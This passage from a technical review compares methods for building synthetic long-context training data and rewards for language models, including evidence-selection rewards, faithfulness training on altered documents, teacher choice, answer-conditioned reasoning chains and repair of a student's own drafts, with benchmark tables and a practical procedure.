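Here p is the probability that the student selects the passage, and δ is the most that adding it can raise the expected reward. The last factor causes the difficulty. Suppose the student needs all four supporting documents for the Alanje question and selects each independently with a probability of 20%. It has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of selecting the first three, so the signal for the fourth is 125 times weaker than if selecting that document alone could earn the reward.

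The problem shrinks as the student improves. If it selects each document 90% of the time, the last factor is 0.73. The derivation therefore applies mostly to students that often miss evidence, or to questions that need many pieces of it.

An answer-only reward also penalizes good steps in a failed attempt. The 1903 chain correctly identifies the Darien scheme, but GRPO would discourage that step as much as the invented one. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2026) call such attempts "almost there" in *Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping*. They found that failed attempts on FRAMES often mention most of the entities in the correct reasoning, especially on questions the model gets right about half the time.

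Their remedy multiplies the penalty for each step by 1 − v × s, where v is 1 if a judge model rates the step valid and 0 otherwise, and s is the step's similarity to a reference chain. If s is 0.8, the penalty on the Darien step would shrink from −0.58 to about −0.12, while the invented step would keep its full penalty. The student itself writes the reference chain, but with the known reasoning path in its prompt, so a mistake in that path could still mislead the judge.

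### Rewarding the right passages

LongRLVR adds a reward for selecting evidence. The student lists the passages it considers relevant before answering, and a program compares the list with the passages that the question's author marked. The score F is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

F = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

total reward = A + 0.1 × F + 0.9 × A × F

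A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The middle term rewards finding evidence even when the answer is wrong, and the last term gives most of the credit only when the answer is right. If we treat the documents cited in each Alanje chain as its list, the rewards are as follows:

| Alanje chain | Answer-only reward | LongRLVR reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good chain, with citations | 1 | 2 |
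| Chain ending in 1903 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Loughborough chain | 1 | 1 |

The good chain now earns more than the Loughborough chain, whereas the answer-only reward gives both the same score. But the program checks only the list, so an invented chain that listed all four documents and ended in 1698 would also earn 2. Attribution F1 has the same weakness.

Qwen3-235B-A22B generated 46,000 questions about books, papers and code, marked the evidence, and graded its own output. Chen and colleagues kept only questions rated above 9 out of 10, then used this data to train three instruct models in three ways. RULER-QA is the question-answering part of RULER, and LongReason is a multiple-choice reasoning test.

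| Model and training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, start | 62.8 | 30.4 | 49.3 |
| SFT | 64.7 | 31.2 | 49.6 |
| Answer-only reward | 67.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| LongRLVR | 80.3 | 36.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M, start | 65.0 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| SFT | 64.5 | 33.2 | 67.4 |
| Answer-only reward | 66.9 | 32.4 | 69.3 |
| LongRLVR | 78.7 | 38.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, start | 75.2 | 40.2 | 73.6 |
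| SFT | 72.2 | 39.6 | 71.2 |
| Answer-only reward | 73.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
| LongRLVR | 88.9 | 46.5 | 78.4 |

Even with strictly selected questions, SFT and the answer-only reward both left the 14B model slightly below its starting score on all three tests, so reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent a loss. Training on the same questions with LongRLVR's evidence reward raised all three models above their starting scores on every test, by 3.9 to 17.6 points. Faulty questions therefore cannot have been the main obstacle for the models trained with the answer-only reward.

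The answer reward is still necessary. When the Qwen 7B model was trained only to select passages, its score on LongBench v2 rose quickly but later declined.

LongRLVR also tests how much the quality of the training questions matters. Its student model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-1M, scored 38.6 on LongBench v2 after training on the best-rated questions, 36.6 with middle-rated ones and 34.8 with the worst. Even the worst questions raised the model's score from its starting point of 33.0. The ratings combine clarity, correctness of the answer and whether the evidence is necessary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers. With only 503 test questions, the 3.8-point gap between best and worst is only suggestive.

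### Making memory unreliable

Another way to reward grounding is to train on documents that contradict what the student remembers. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CANOE, which takes facts from the Wikidata database and has GPT-4o write a passage and question around each. The answer comes from the database, so GPT-4o cannot get it wrong, but it can still write a passage that fails to support it. For some questions, CANOE replaces the true answer with a false one before GPT-4o writes the passage, so a student that answers from memory gets no reward.

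The student writes its reasoning, a full answer and a short answer. A program checks the short answer. To check the full answer, the researchers give it to the model in place of the passage and see whether the model can still answer the question correctly. A third reward covers the format.

They compared CANOE with SFT on the same 10,000 questions, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. FaithEval is a multiple-choice test with passages that contradict common knowledge, and the average covers 11 datasets:

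| Training | Llama, FaithEval | Llama, average | Qwen, FaithEval | Qwen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.0 | 57.4 | 56.1 | 60.2 |
| SFT | 43.0 | 56.4 | 50.3 | 58.4 |
| CANOE | 74.6 | 73.6 | 70.5 | 72.4 |

SFT made both models worse at following the passages in FaithEval, while reinforcement learning on the same questions made them much better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the SFT data contained only short answers, while CANOE also trained the models to reason. Several of the tests also resemble the training data in using altered facts.

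When only the short answer was rewarded, the Llama student began copying pieces of the passage even when the task called for a summary or a full explanation. Its quality score on long responses fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5, but reached 79.7 with all three rewards. Replacing the altered passages with factual ones lowered exact match on the short tasks from 67.7 to 62.6, so the contradictions did contribute to accuracy on those tasks.

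However, the reward for full answers checks only whether a response leads to the right short answer, not whether every statement has support. The Loughborough chain would pass because a reader can tell that its answer is 1698. CANOE's training passages are also fairly short, so its results show that a student can learn to rely on a passage over its memory, but not that it can find the right passage in a long document.

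## How should a stronger model's outputs be prepared for fine-tuning?

How a developer prepares a teacher's outputs seems to matter at least as much as the teacher's strength. The most promising measures are keeping only questions that can't be answered without the documents and building the reasoning from the student's own attempts. Some developers may not need synthetic long-context examples.

### Does a stronger teacher help?

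Using a stronger model to write the training data sometimes helps, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues had four teacher models write LongFaith's reasoning chains for about 2,000 questions, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version. One teacher was that same model before fine-tuning. The first three columns give exact match, and the LongBench columns give F1.

| Teacher | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | LongBench, single-document | LongBench, multi-document |
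|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the starting model) | 35.4 | 59.4 | 54.6 | 29.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 38.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 44.8 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.6 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 42.0 | 55.7 |

The 70B teacher produced the best student on MuSiQue and the worst on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Averaged over the first three tests, the students scored 49.8, 49.9, 51.1 and 53.9, in the order of the table. Sampling error could easily explain all of these differences except the lead of about four points that GPT-4o mini's student had over the students of the two small teachers. The student that learned from its own starting model gained more than 80% as much as GPT-4o mini's student, although much of both gains came from learning the answer format. Stronger teachers have a clearer advantage on LongBench, where the texts are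 longer.

This comparison probably understates the value of a strong teacher, because LongFaith's prompt supplies the correct answer and the supporting passages. Without them, the teacher would have to find the evidence and work out the answer itself.

LongForge's teacher works without verified answers, but a smaller teacher was good enough there too. When Chen and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with Qwen3.8-27B, the student's average rose by 0.31 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.62 between training runs. In *LONGZERO*, questions the students wrote themselves worked slightly better than those from a 397-billion-parameter teacher.

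A teacher that is better at a task can even produce a worse student. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, had three models answer the same questions and trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each set of answers. On CL-Bench, the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, solved 27.0% of tasks and its student solved 19.7%. Qwen3.8-2.4T solved 23.9%, but its student solved 22.8%. The third teacher, GLM-5.2, solved 20.9% and its student 19.8%.

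The best teacher in that experiment came from the student's own model family, which may have helped. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on text that various models had generated without any prompt (*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*). The model improved most when trained on its own text, and next most on text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with a different training recipe, helped less, and text from a Llama model often made the student worse. This training involved no questions or documents, so it is only indirect evidence about reasoning chains.

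### Should the teacher see the answer?

Giving the teacher model the correct answer prevents most wrong conclusions, which were the most common defect in the reasoning chains ChatGPT wrote without the answer. But the method requires verified answers, which few private document collections have. If a supposedly verified answer is wrong, the teacher will probably justify it anyway.

The reasoning can also run backward. In the good Alanje chain, step 2 places the All Saints Church in Lockerbie, but the link between Lockerbie and Gaddafi's Libya appears only in step 5, after the chain has reached 1698. Someone who didn't know the answer would need that link first, to tell which All Saints Church the question means. The teacher could skip ahead because it had the answer and only four relevant passages. The documents support every step, so a faithfulness check would not flag the order.

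Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much mathematical performance can fall when the model writing the training data is shown the answer. They had Qwen3-8B write chains of thought for 935 problems, with or without the answer in the prompt, and kept only those that reached the correct answer. They then trained copies of the same model on each set and tested them on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The starting model scored 95.2.

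| What the teacher saw | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problem only | 95.1 |
| Answer, with a request to write reasoning that reaches it | 78.9 |
| Answer, with an instruction to derive it first and then state it | 90.7 |
| Answer, with two more neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

Just showing the teacher the answer lowered accuracy by about one point, while asking it to reason toward the answer lowered accuracy by 16. The drop was close to zero on the easiest problems and reached 27 points on olympiad problems. Answer-guided chains were shorter, but length does not explain the drop, because cutting the other chains to the same length left accuracy at 95.0.

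The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of the answer-guided chains, compared with 27% of the chains written without the answer. Students trained only on the early-answer guided chains scored 64.2, and those trained on the other answer-guided chains scored 86.2. Students trained on chains written without the answer for the same two sets of problems scored 94.0 and 94.8, so discarding early-answer chains removes much of the damage but not all of it.

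LongFaith uses almost the same harmful wording in its prompt, which instructs the teacher to reason from the documents and "reach the correct answer". Yet students trained on LongFaith's full version scored ten points higher on MuSiQue than students whose teacher saw neither the answer nor the selected passages. The results differ partly because Lee and colleagues compared only correct chains, while LongFaith's version without ground truth kept the wrong ones. Qwen3-8B also had almost no room to improve on MATH-500, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a lot of room to improve on MuSiQue. Students might score higher still if LongFaith's prompt used the derive-first instruction, which would be easy to try.

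Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests, but a loss can occur on them. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, trained three small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 fields. The students did worse when the teacher was given the answer to every question and explained it than when the teacher answered unaided. This happened even though the teacher was prompted to write as if solving the question from scratch, with natural uncertainty and self-correction.

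They also tried revealing the answer only after the teacher made a mistake. The teacher then continued its failed reasoning, identified the error and reached the right option. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, students trained on these outputs averaged 52.5% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for those trained on unaided answers. With 2,048 tokens, the two were practically equal. Revealing answers selectively was therefore harmless here, but not clearly useful.

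### LongForge's filter and repair loop

A developer without verified answers can still check the teacher's reasoning against the documents. LongForge does this before an example enters the training set:

1. The teacher reads a document and writes five questions, each requiring evidence from several places and more than one reasoning step.
2. It answers each question from the full document.
3. The analyzer builds the reasoning graph and measures correctness and completeness.
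4. If an answer fails, the teacher receives its previous answer and up to six specific problems, such as a claim that does not follow from the document, and answers again. It gets at most three such attempts.

The 1903 chain would fail this check because only three of its five steps have support. The feedback would quote the sentence on formal British colonization and explain its error. It would not mention 1698, so the teacher would not have a known answer to justify. The teacher would have to return to the Darien scheme on its own and might replace one wrong answer with another.

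Re-answering raised the pass rate for 20,480 answers from 87.5% to 99.2%, compared with 55.5% for the older sets. Because the same DeepSeek model writes, checks and rewrites the answers, this rise is weaker evidence than a human audit of the repaired answers would be. Passing also doesn't mean that every step is correct, since 94% of the kept answers have at least six steps and so need a correctness of only 0.75 to pass.

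One advantage of repairing failures over discarding them is that repair keeps most of the hard questions. Longer chains fail more often, so a filter tends to leave easier questions, as it did in MuSiQue-Attribute.

The process takes about 137 model calls per accepted example. Writing the question and answer takes fewer than two of them, and searching every chunk of the document for evidence takes about three quarters. A training set of 2,048 examples would need roughly 280,000 calls. I doubt the check is worthwhile for a teacher whose first answers mostly pass, since no experiment has shown how much it improves the student. Asking the teacher to quote its evidence takes much less computation, because ordinary code can verify quotations. Students in the LongCrafter experiment also lost four or five points without citations.

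### Altering documents so that memory fails

A teacher that has already seen a public document during pretraining can answer questions about it without reading it. Wu and colleagues therefore first had GLM-5.2 alter the 3,515 documents they collected, which included court opinions, company filings, technical standards and game manuals. It renamed people and organizations, changed numbers, renumbered sections and reordered lists. In one case, a model that had answered questions about a well-known standard perfectly from memory scored nearly zero after the changes.

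If the passage about the Darien scheme gave 1723 instead of 1698, for instance, a reasoning chain written from memory would end in 1698 and be easy to catch. The answer faithful to the passage would be historically false, so the example teaches the student to trust the document over its memory.

The researchers then tested each question individually. The teacher answered once with the document and once without it, and a judge model measured what share of a list of criteria each answer met. With p₊ for the share met with the document and p₋ for the share met without it, they kept a question only if

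p₊ ≥ 0.60, p₋ ≤ 0.30 and p₊ − p₋ ≥ 0.40

Meeting seven of ten criteria with the document and two without it is a pass, but meeting six and three is a fail because the document makes too little difference. About a third of the examples failed at first. GLM-5.2, which had written the original questions, wrote a new question and new criteria for each failed example, and these had to pass the same test.

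Supervised fine-tuning on the resulting 9,625 examples raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 13.7% to 22.8% on CL-Bench. The training responses were the teacher's unpolished reasoning and answers. With only 1,000 examples, the model reached 20.2%. Reinforcement learning on the same questions then raised the score to 24.6%, but responses became longer and failed slightly more often on criteria that penalize hallucination.

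Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 31.1% on tasks with fictional or unclear sources, where memory could not help, and from 9.0% to 12.2% on tasks from public documents. This difference fits the idea that the student learned to rely on its context, though the public-document tasks may also be harder. SimpleQA, which tests factual recall without documents, fell from 20.9 to 18.7, so the training may slightly hurt a model that must also answer from memory.

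It is harder to tell which part of the process helped. With 3,000 examples each, a student trained on questions that had passed the with-and-without test scored 19.2%, and one trained on unselected questions scored 17.8%. That difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, but two thirds of the unselected questions would have passed the test anyway, which makes any effect harder to detect. The main ablations do not compare altered with unaltered documents, so they do not show that the alterations alone caused the nine-point gain.

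### Starting from the student's own attempts

A correct and well-grounded reasoning chain may still be hard for a particular student model to learn from. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) address this in *Beyond the Answer* with ReDiST, a method that edits the student's own drafts. They tested it on MuSiQue, so their evidence is closer to long-document reasoning than the mathematical work is.

The student attempts each question four times. If its best draft has the right answer, a teacher revises the reasoning against the supplied evidence, without receiving the verified answer separately. If the draft is wrong, the teacher gets the verified answer and repairs the reasoning. A frozen copy of the student then reads the question, the evidence and each candidate chain of reasoning. The researchers discard chains from which it cannot recover the right answer and, from the rest, keep the one that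 makes that answer most probable.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B after training only on MuSiQue questions. The first three columns are exact match. QuALITY is a multiple-choice test on long texts.

| Training responses | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Verified answers only, no reasoning | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
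| Student's correct chains, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| Student's best chains, unedited | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 | Not reported |
| Teacher's chains, written without the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 | Not reported |
| ReDiST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

Training on verified answers alone raised scores on MuSiQue by 22 points but lowered them on QuALITY by ten. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same kind of training lowered the scores of three of the four student models tested, by up to 19 points. Unfaithful reasoning could not have caused these drops, because the training responses contained no reasoning. A score below the starting model's is therefore not, by itself, evidence of unfaithful data.

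Omitting the student's draft lowered the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 20 points, although the teacher had the same evidence and the same access to answers. Revealing the answer so the teacher could repair failed drafts also seems to have helped. Without those repairs, the score fell by only 0.7 points on MuSiQue but by about six on both 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. This is the best sign that answer guidance can be useful with documents if the teacher uses it to fix a specific failure.

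The choice of teacher affected the student's score even though the repair rates were nearly equal. Qwen3-14B and Gemma4-26B-A4B each repaired about 62% of failed drafts, but the student scored 68.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the Qwen teacher and 62.4 with the Gemma teacher.

ReDiST also changes how much the final answer counts during training. In the usual loss, a long chain outweighs a short answer, so the researchers use

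loss = (1 − w) × average loss over all response tokens + w × average loss over answer tokens

The student scored 68.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA with w = 0.15, compared with 65.2 with w = 0. It scored 41.7 when trained on the answer tokens alone (w = 1) and 47.8 when trained on the reasoning alone. All four cases used the same reasoning chains.

Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, also build training data from a student's mistakes, but only in mathematics. They sample several attempts and calculate two quantities:

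error rate = wrong attempts ÷ all attempts

error consistency = attempts with the most common wrong answer ÷ wrong attempts

Suppose a student attempts the Alanje question 32 times, giving the correct answer, 1698, in 12 attempts, 1903 in 16 and other years in four. Its error rate is 20/32, or 0.63, and its error consistency is 16/20, or 0.8. Zhu and colleagues would call this a stubborn error and ask the teacher for several ways around the misconception. They ask for a complete, structured method when errors are scattered, and for a minimal correction when errors are occasional.

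One method chooses the correct teacher solution whose first eight sentences after the student's mistake are most probable under the student. The rationale is that the student mainly needs to get past the mistake and can continue more easily from there. Both students tested had their highest average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks with this method.

However, probability under the student model is a poor predictor of whether a whole training set will help. Alemohammad and colleagues compared two sets of generated text that were about equally probable under the student, and only one helped. When the student must reason from a document, selecting chains by probability could also favor the wrong one, because the student may assign a higher probability to a memorized fact than to a surprising one in the document. A developer who selects chains this way should first remove those with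 unsupported steps.

### Are long examples necessary?

Synthetic long-context examples may be unnecessary if the model has already had enough long-context pretraining. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on 40 billion tokens of books, code repositories and shorter text. They then fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of short conversations. The resulting model outperformed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on most long-context tasks, and adding long synthetic instructions to the fine-tuning data did not improve it.

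*Cache Me If You Can* (2025) reports a similar result for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, the starting model in several of the experiments above. After fine-tuning on UltraChat and a second general instruction dataset, the model performed almost as well as the official instruct version.

These findings conflict with the LongAlign experiment, where adding long examples to short conversations clearly helped. The tests may explain part of the difference, because Gao and colleagues developed their model on tasks such as retrieving values, ranking passages, classifying from examples and summarizing, few of which need a written chain of reasoning. Short conversations may be enough to teach a model to follow requests about a long text, but not to combine information from four passages. Still, a student trained only on short data is a useful baseline. If it does as well as one trained on synthetic long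 examples, the developer can leave those examples out and does not have to check whether they are faithful.

### A practical procedure

The evidence supports the following order of work for a developer who has a starting model and a set of teacher outputs:

1. Score the starting model with the same prompt that the student will use. In the LongFaith experiment, a change of prompt alone moved the starting model's F1 on MuSiQue by ten points. The score should also tolerate different ways of presenting an answer, or learning the format will look like learning to reason. A pretrained model can't follow the prompt reliably, so the fairer baseline there is a copy trained on short conversations.

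2. Audit about 200 examples step by step before training. With LongForge's analyzer this takes around 20,000 model calls. If 30% of the examples turn out to have mostly unsupported steps, the true share is probably within about six points of that. Someone should read the flagged steps, because even the two expert auditors often disagreed about support. If the teacher saw the answers, a simple text search can also show how early each chain states its answer, which was the warning sign in mathematics.

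3. Train a second copy with the documents removed, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues did in *Generalizing From Short to Long*, to check that the data teaches the student to read. Answering each question with and without its document then helps to identify which examples to replace.

4. Match the form and length of the answers to the intended use. LongFaith's answers were all names, dates and the like, which probably cost its student points on yes-or-no questions. A student that needs to reason should also see written reasoning, since the tersest students in the LongFaith experiment scored lowest. When comparing two training sets, the developer should equalize answer length, or the comparison may mostly measure that.

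5. Test the student on questions from outside the training source, including kinds that the training data lacks. On MuSiQue alone, training Qwen3-8B on bare answers looks like a large success, and only the other tests reveal the losses. LongFaith's students likewise did well on MuSiQue questions in LongCrafter's retest but poorly on LooGLE. Some of the test documents should contradict common knowledge, so that a student cannot succeed from memory.
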